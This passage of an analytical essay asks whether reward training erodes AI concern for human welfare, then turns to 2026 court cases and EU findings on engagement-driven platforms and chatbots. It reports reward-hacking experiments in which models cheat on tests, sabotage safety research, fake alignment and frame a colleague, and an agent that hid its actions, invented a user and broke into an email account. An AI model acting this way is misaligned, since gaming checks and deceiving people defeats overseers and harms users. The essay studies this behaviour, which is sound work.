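Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is best understood as strengthening whatever computations led to it, rather than as a goal. On this account, if someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, approach it and pick it up. It strengthens thoughts about the button only if those thoughts were already guiding what the robot did. If a robot that cares about tidying later works out that it could press the button itself, it has a reason not to, because doing so would gradually train it to press the button instead of tidying.

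Turner argues that selecting systems for high scores doesn't necessarily produce systems that want high scores, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies a high score, such as reaching the door or reaching something red. He is also not persuaded by theorems proving that certain algorithms find the best possible strategy, as the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's small simulation did. The guarantee doesn't cover real systems, because they can't try everything. A person who learned the way the theorems describe would be bound to cross the world to try cocaine, because it would be so rewarding.

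Turner limits his argument to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without first learning a model of the world. He had not analysed what happens when developers start from a pretrained language model, and he accepted that training on many different tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common. Developers now train many chatbots and coding agents by starting from a pretrained model and rewarding it on many tasks. A language model has also learned about tests, marks and cheating before its first rewarded task, so it already has thoughts about the score that training can strengthen.

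Whether training has stopped also matters. *Two notions of a goal* points out that a system with a training cut-off only acts on what it has learned, whereas a system without one keeps learning while it acts. Even if a feed never wants clicks, a company that retrains it on last night's clicks will keep correcting any tendency that loses them.

### How much of the inference survives

The following invented example shows three goals that a chatbot might learn from thumbs-up ratings.

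| What the chatbot pursues | User wants a recipe | User wants praise for a harmful plan | User cannot leave a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up clicks | Good recipe | Praise | No reason to help |
| A pleased user | Good recipe | Praise | Tries to please |
| The user's interests | Good recipe | Warning | Tries to help |

If training contains only requests like the one for a recipe, all three chatbots earn the same score, so training can't favour any of them. The chatbot may still care about its users even though the objective doesn't measure their welfare, especially if it had learned something like concern before the ratings began. Hubinger and colleagues and Turner both argue that an objective that ignores welfare doesn't necessarily produce a system that is indifferent to it.

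But if the training conversations include harmful plans and the users reward praise, a chatbot that warns people scores worse than the others, and training weakens whatever made it warn them. Williams and colleagues produced this result with simulated users. Both arguments are therefore compatible with a narrower claim, that training tends to erode concern for welfare in the kinds of situation where that concern lowers the score. Experiments are needed to determine how far the erosion spreads beyond those situations.

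### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

Anthropic published the best-known experiment on such spreading, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in November 2025. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), who tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute, describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic's researchers first gave a language model information about some ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on invented articles and blog posts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training, where a program could pass the tests without solving the problem. One cheat ends the program with a success code before any test runs.

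The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding tests. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with their training.

Anthropic then told the models during training that the cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. Both versions were rewarded for cheating on tests, and the score didn't measure anyone's welfare, so the score alone can't explain why they turned out differently. Golechha and colleagues suggest that, without being told that cheating is acceptable, a model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

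Three groups ran similar experiments on models that anyone can download: Golechha and colleagues, Jose and Stastny (2026) in *Shallow Beliefs*, and Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

| Experiment | Models | Wider misbehaviour after learning to cheat | Effect of calling cheating acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) | Inconsistent | Unclear |
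| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | Clear increase | Prevented the increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS (120 billion) | Almost none | Not tested |

In one test by Golechha and colleagues, the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. After reading invented documents and learning to cheat, Olmo models fabricated evidence against a colleague in 15% to 65% of trials, depending on the run. On the other tests, the same models misbehaved in at most 15% of trials. The result for the most misaligned model is hard to interpret, because the version of it that had no opportunity to cheat also drifted towards misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues tried each description of the cheating in only one training run, so their unclear result is weak evidence against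 inoculation.

Jose and Stastny gave their model 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Their misbehaviour in five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale from 0 to 1. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained their models on a wider range of tasks and never told them about the cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it sometimes replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet GPT-OSS and Kimi both scored close to zero on Anthropic's tests of wider misbehaviour, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the reverse of inoculation, telling a model that cheating was terrible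 and evil while rewarding it for cheating. The model kept cheating but still did not misbehave elsewhere.

The researchers think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried one exploit and gave up, while a system that wanted reward above all would presumably have kept looking. This fits Turner's view fairly well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* claims that cheating teaches a model to treat the evaluator as something to game, and that this strategy can grow into deception. The result counts against a general form of that claim. But short or badly tuned training could also explain the result, and both models became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of insecure code.

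### Misbehaviour that returns in the right context

Calling the cheating acceptable may hide the wider misbehaviour instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when they told it they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when they said they were bored on a road trip.

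Models trained with inoculation prompts showed a similar pattern. They behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when their instructions resembled the ones used in training, even if the new instructions meant the opposite. These models learned from fixed examples, not by reinforcement learning. The problem shrank, but did not disappear, when the examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, as they probably would in a company's real training. The inoculation results therefore show that how training describes cheating affects how a model behaves later, but they don't establish that an inoculated model is safe in every setting.

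### Christiano's warning

In 2019, Paul Christiano imagined a society that slowly loses its way by optimising proxies. His warning was more urgent at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he sees a high risk of AI systems taking over by late 2029. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings. He and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, called this method a temporary band-aid because it rewards a system for getting a high score and does not teach it to help people.

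Paul Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

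His main example was a Claude agent in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done, invented another user to vouch for the request and broke into the maintainer's email. This is good evidence that an agent can treat a person as an obstacle, but it doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing a score, the completed task or something else.

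Christiano's warning doesn't depend on what goal the system ends up with. If graders reward work that looks finished, training strengthens any deception that makes it look finished. Turner's argument therefore doesn't address the warning. Better graders would partly address it, and Patel reports that Christiano expects them to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano's estimate of the risk also depends on how quickly AI improves and how well companies guard it, and experiments on cheating can't determine either.

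### Concern learned from human writing

There are also reasons to expect language models to have some concern for people. Developers first train them on human writing, in which people who help others usually also care what happens to them. If Turner is right that reward strengthens the computations that produced a good answer, rewarding a model for good advice may strengthen its reasoning about the user's interests, provided it used such reasoning to produce the advice.

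The experiments on cheating give this view some unexpected support. Jose and Stastny presume that cheating spreads because the model has already learned from text to associate it with wrongdoing. A model with no sense of right and wrong would not make that association. The resulting behaviour also does not look much like indifference. Dubiński and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then praised Nazis, which a merely indifferent system would have no reason to do. Such models seem more like fictional villains, and if training can strengthen a villainous character, it can presumably strengthen a decent one.

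Some developers try to do this with written principles, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution. Jose and Stastny give a reason for caution. They trained their model on about 56,000 invented documents saying that cheating on tests helps developers find weaknesses and is compatible with good behaviour. The model then defended this view in questionnaires and debates. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. A model's stated values may therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

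Another set of documents worked as intended. They linked cheating to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already have, and after learning to cheat the model reasoned more this way. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations more easily than they can override old ones. If so, an association between helping and caring that a model has absorbed from human writing might also be hard to remove. But Jose and Stastny tested only one model and used far less text than companies probably use to teach written principles, so Anthropic's method may well work better. They also cite an OpenAI study in which Korbak and colleagues found that training on documents about good behaviour often had little effect after further training or in more realistic tests.

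### Holding the score fixed

The test for indifferent behaviour keeps the proxy score the same and varies the effect on people. None of these experiments applies it cleanly, though ManagerBench comes closest. Simhi and colleagues put models in charge of farms, hospitals and other businesses, and made them choose between a harmful option that met the business goal and a safe option that served that goal less well. In some scenarios the harm fell on people, and in others only on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

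| Model | Did not choose the safe option when people would suffer | Chose the harmful option when only objects would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 93% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 85% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 13% |

The figures for harm to people include a small number of unclear answers. Every model was more careful with people than with furniture, though Qwen-3-8B only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4 usually protected the furniture too, which suggests a general aversion to anything described as harm. Simhi and colleagues also varied the share of people affected between 5% and 15%, and all the models chose the harmful option less often when it affected more people. So these models did not behave indifferently, but adding a sentence that stressed the importance of the goal reduced some models' avoidance of harm by more than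 ten percentage points.

However, the goal in these scenarios was an instruction, not the score used to train the models. Their developers had probably rewarded them for avoiding harm, so training may have favoured the safe option. The scenarios about people and those about objects also had different storylines, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a language model on coding tasks scored only by the number of tests passed. The researchers would then give the original and the trained copy pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. For example, each might have to repair the software that sends reminders to hospital staff. Two repairs pass every test and take equal effort, but the more obvious one delays some reminders by an hour. In one version the reminders are about patients' pain relief, and in the other they are about watering the lobby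 plants. If the trained copy chooses the obvious repair equally often in both versions, it is behaving indifferently. If the original model chose that repair less often when it delayed pain relief reminders, training on the score has weakened the model's care for patients.

Such an experiment would need just under 400 tasks of each version to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in how often a model chooses the obvious repair, whereas a study of feeds that surveys well-being may need tens of thousands of people.

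The model may also recognise the test, which is a harder problem. Christiano warned in Toronto that systems already adjust their behaviour when they think someone is evaluating them (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Golechha and colleagues found that telling one of their models it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically, though their samples were small. Reading a model's written reasoning would not always help, because some of their models wrote as if they were solving a problem honestly and then cheated.

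Even a clear result would show only how a model behaves. A model that protects the patients may be concerned for them, or it may have learned the habits of careful programmers. To tell these apart, researchers would need tasks in which the usual careful practice is bad for the patients, so the model would have to depart from it to help them.

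## Courts and regulators judge engagement design, 2026

In 2026, American juries and the European Commission examined what platform companies knew about the risks of their designs, what they did about those risks and what they told the public. People who sue a platform don't have to prove that its software has motives.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She said this addicted her and made her mental health problems worse. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

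The plaintiff's lawyers criticised features that they said hook young users, such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also lists algorithmic recommendations. The judge instructed jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

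That instruction limits what we can conclude from the verdict about ranking by engagement, because a ranking formula affects people mainly through the posts it selects. Suppose a feed had learned to show a girl diet videos because she lingered on them. The jurors could have considered the endless supply of videos, but not what the videos said about weight.

The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains seven yes-or-no questions. Two are about whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and whether this negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm" to K.G.M. The other five are about whether Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users wouldn't realise it, whether Meta failed to give an adequate warning that a reasonable company would have given, and whether that failure was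 a substantial factor in the harm. The jury answered yes to every question for both Meta and YouTube. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question, according to Good Morning America, and the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

"Knew or should have known" covers both a company that ignored its own researchers and one that never looked into the matter, so we can't tell from these answers which description fits Meta. MLex reports that the jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. California's civil code defines malice to include despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. This is about as close as the law comes to finding someone indifferent to welfare, but it applies to the people running a company, and the jury could have found oppression or fraud instead.

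The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused a new trial on 9 June. Meta and then YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, so a higher court may still overturn the verdict (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The $6 million is tiny for either company, but this was a test case for thousands of similar lawsuits, and three thousand awards of that size would total $18 billion.

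### One person's injury and the average user

Meta's main defence was that K.G.M.'s problems had other causes. Its lawyers pointed to her turbulent home life, and the company said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. She had to prove only that Meta's negligence was a substantial factor in her illness, so this defence was weaker than it would have been if she had needed to prove that Instagram was the main cause. A difficult home and a compulsive app can both be substantial factors in the same illness. The jury split responsibility 70–30 between the two companies, but it didn't estimate how much of her illness came from the apps and how much from her home life.

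YouTube argued that it resembles television more than social media. According to its records, K.G.M. watched Shorts, its endlessly scrolling short videos, for an average of about one minute a day. But that figure covers only Shorts, which launched in 2020, when she was about 14, so it excludes her childhood use of YouTube and autoplay on ordinary videos.

A verdict like this is compatible with the small average effects that researchers found when they paid people to leave social media. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app lowers the well-being of one young user in 10,000 by two standard deviations and doesn't affect anyone else. With 50 million young users, it would seriously harm 5,000 people, and each might have a good case. The average effect would be 0.0002 of a standard deviation. A simple experiment would need about 390 million people in each group to detect an effect that small,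 far more than the app's 50 million young users.

Courts can find harms that don't show up in averages. But even a long run of verdicts against the companies wouldn't show that the average user is worse off, because most people who sue believe the apps have hurt them.

### The states' cases against Meta

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found Meta liable under the state's consumer protection law. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* says the jury found that the company had misled people about how safe Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were, and had enabled the sexual exploitation of children on these services. The award was $375 million, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Social media lawsuits meta facebook instagram tiktok* (2026), which reproduces news coverage of the case. In a second phase, which Crowell &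 Moring's note dates to 4 May, New Mexico argued before a judge that Meta was a public nuisance. The state wanted the judge to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay and to limit minors to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

A much larger case went to trial on 18 August in a federal court in Oakland, California. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, and four of them (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) went first. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states accused Meta of choosing designs that drove excessive use by children, lying about the risks, and illegally collecting data on children under 13.

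In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had rejected Meta's attempt to dispose of the claims before trial. She found factual disputes over deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about its under-13 users, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The states had enough evidence for a trial but had not proved their case.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury that the company consistently put profit before safety and focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental health. He explained that Meta earns nothing from people who put the app down (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

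Béjar's account fits Facebook's refusal in 2020 to adopt fixes that would materially reduce "meaningful social interactions". But "consistently" seems too strong, because in 2018 Facebook adopted a ranking that it expected to reduce time spent, although it did so partly to stop a decline in comments and posts. Béjar's description of the company's priorities also doesn't establish how much the resulting products harmed people.

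Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's record on child safety. Lawyers questioned him about how few teenagers used "Take a Break", an optional reminder to stop scrolling, according to Ruwitch (2026) in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*. Low use weakens the defence that users have controls, because a control that hardly anyone uses can't do much good. Use would also be low if teenagers didn't want to stop. Mark Zuckerberg had testified in Los Angeles and was due to testify in Oakland, but the case ended before he could.

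### What the settlement changes

Meta settled on 26 August with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. Texas reached a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. If paid in full, the larger settlement would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. About 30% of that money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and making matching payments.

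The new restrictions on users under 18 are probably more important. By default, these users get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit. If rival platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, stop notifications during school hours and offer a feed that isn't personalised.

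Most of these terms limit use without changing the ranking objective. A teenager who keeps the personalised feed could still see posts chosen for engagement for up to two hours a day. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a limit like this helps people who impulsively stay after they have had enough. It doesn't change what they see before then, and it also cuts off people who are still enjoying the feed.

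Gonzalez Rogers asked how the restrictions would work for teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to monitor their accounts. But she said she wouldn't prolong the litigation "for a tweak", according to the Daily Journal, and entered the consent judgment the same day. The states' claims ended without a verdict. Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, under an independent auditor. Individuals and school districts can still sue.

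The settlement may also produce better evidence about teenagers' well-being. Meta will fund an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. But teenagers who consent may differ from those who don't. And if everyone gets the two-hour limit at about the same time, researchers will have no comparable group without it. Introducing the limit in randomly chosen places first would have been much more informative.

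### Whether design can be separated from speech

Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports some critics' concern that the concessions the states won in the settlement would have failed constitutional scrutiny if a law or court order had required them. A rule that limits how long a 17-year-old may read lawful posts restricts her speech rights as well as Meta's business. Meta agreed to the terms, so no court had to decide whether the First Amendment allows them.

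The objection to the Los Angeles verdict is that it may in effect punish publishing. Infinite scroll wouldn't hook anyone if the posts were blank, so its harm must depend partly on the posts. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, and television channels run one programme straight into the next, to hold their audiences. If publishers risked damages whenever some readers found their work compulsive, many would remove lawful material or make it duller for everyone. Lawyers for Meta and YouTube questioned throughout the trial whether the evidence and arguments encroached on Section 230.

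The opposing view is that platforms are products. *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case*, by the digital rights group EPIC, compares them to a charger that starts a fire. The comparison is fairly convincing for a notification sent at two in the morning, which interrupts a child's sleep whatever it contains. It is less convincing for ranking, where the platform chooses which speech to show.

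In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated platforms' selection and ordering of posts under their own content standards as protected expression. The Court did not decide whether that protection extends to feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A feed that only maximises engagement may therefore have a weaker free speech defence than one that also applies quality standards, which gives companies a legal reason to show that their ranking reflects more than user behaviour.

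### Preliminary findings in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission can therefore act without identifying an injured person. In 2026 it issued three preliminary findings about engagement design.

| Date | Service | Alleged breach |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll |
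| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including autoplay and infinite scroll |
| 6 November | TikTok | Failing to assess and reduce the risk of harmful "rabbit holes" |

In February the Commission said that TikTok's steady supply of new videos could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. A fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance (Stokel-Walker 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Meta's maximum fine is about $12 billion (Stanciuc 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). None of the three findings is a final decision.

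The November finding is the most relevant to the argument about proxies because it concerns what TikTok's personalised "For You" feed selects. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) explains that the Commission was particularly worried about young people and vulnerable adults repeatedly seeing content that can damage their mental health. The jurors in Los Angeles had to ignore this kind of evidence. Dittmer says the finding closely resembles Amnesty International research, which found that children who engaged with videos about mental health could end up with feeds full of depressive and suicidal content.

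A system that learns from engagement would produce that pattern if it treated a distressed child's attention as interest. But the Commission has to show only that TikTok failed to assess or reduce the risk adequately, not that the videos made children more depressed. A company could fail in that duty even if the average effect turned out to be small.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and giving it simulated compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They also say that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others.

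The eight states allege that OpenAI broke state consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that cover the whole industry. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. In early December, seven weeks after the eight suits were filed, their allegations remained unproven.

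The part about agreeableness has some support from OpenAI, which said of its GPT-4o update that training partly on users' thumbs-up clicks had probably increased flattery. The part about time is harder to assess, since OpenAI said in 2025 that it wasn't trying to hold people's attention. Internal records of how the company trained its models and chose which to release could help settle this, much as Facebook's documents showed how its managers used "meaningful social interactions".

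The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that request would need a way to tell whether a model was aligned, and researchers have not agreed on one.
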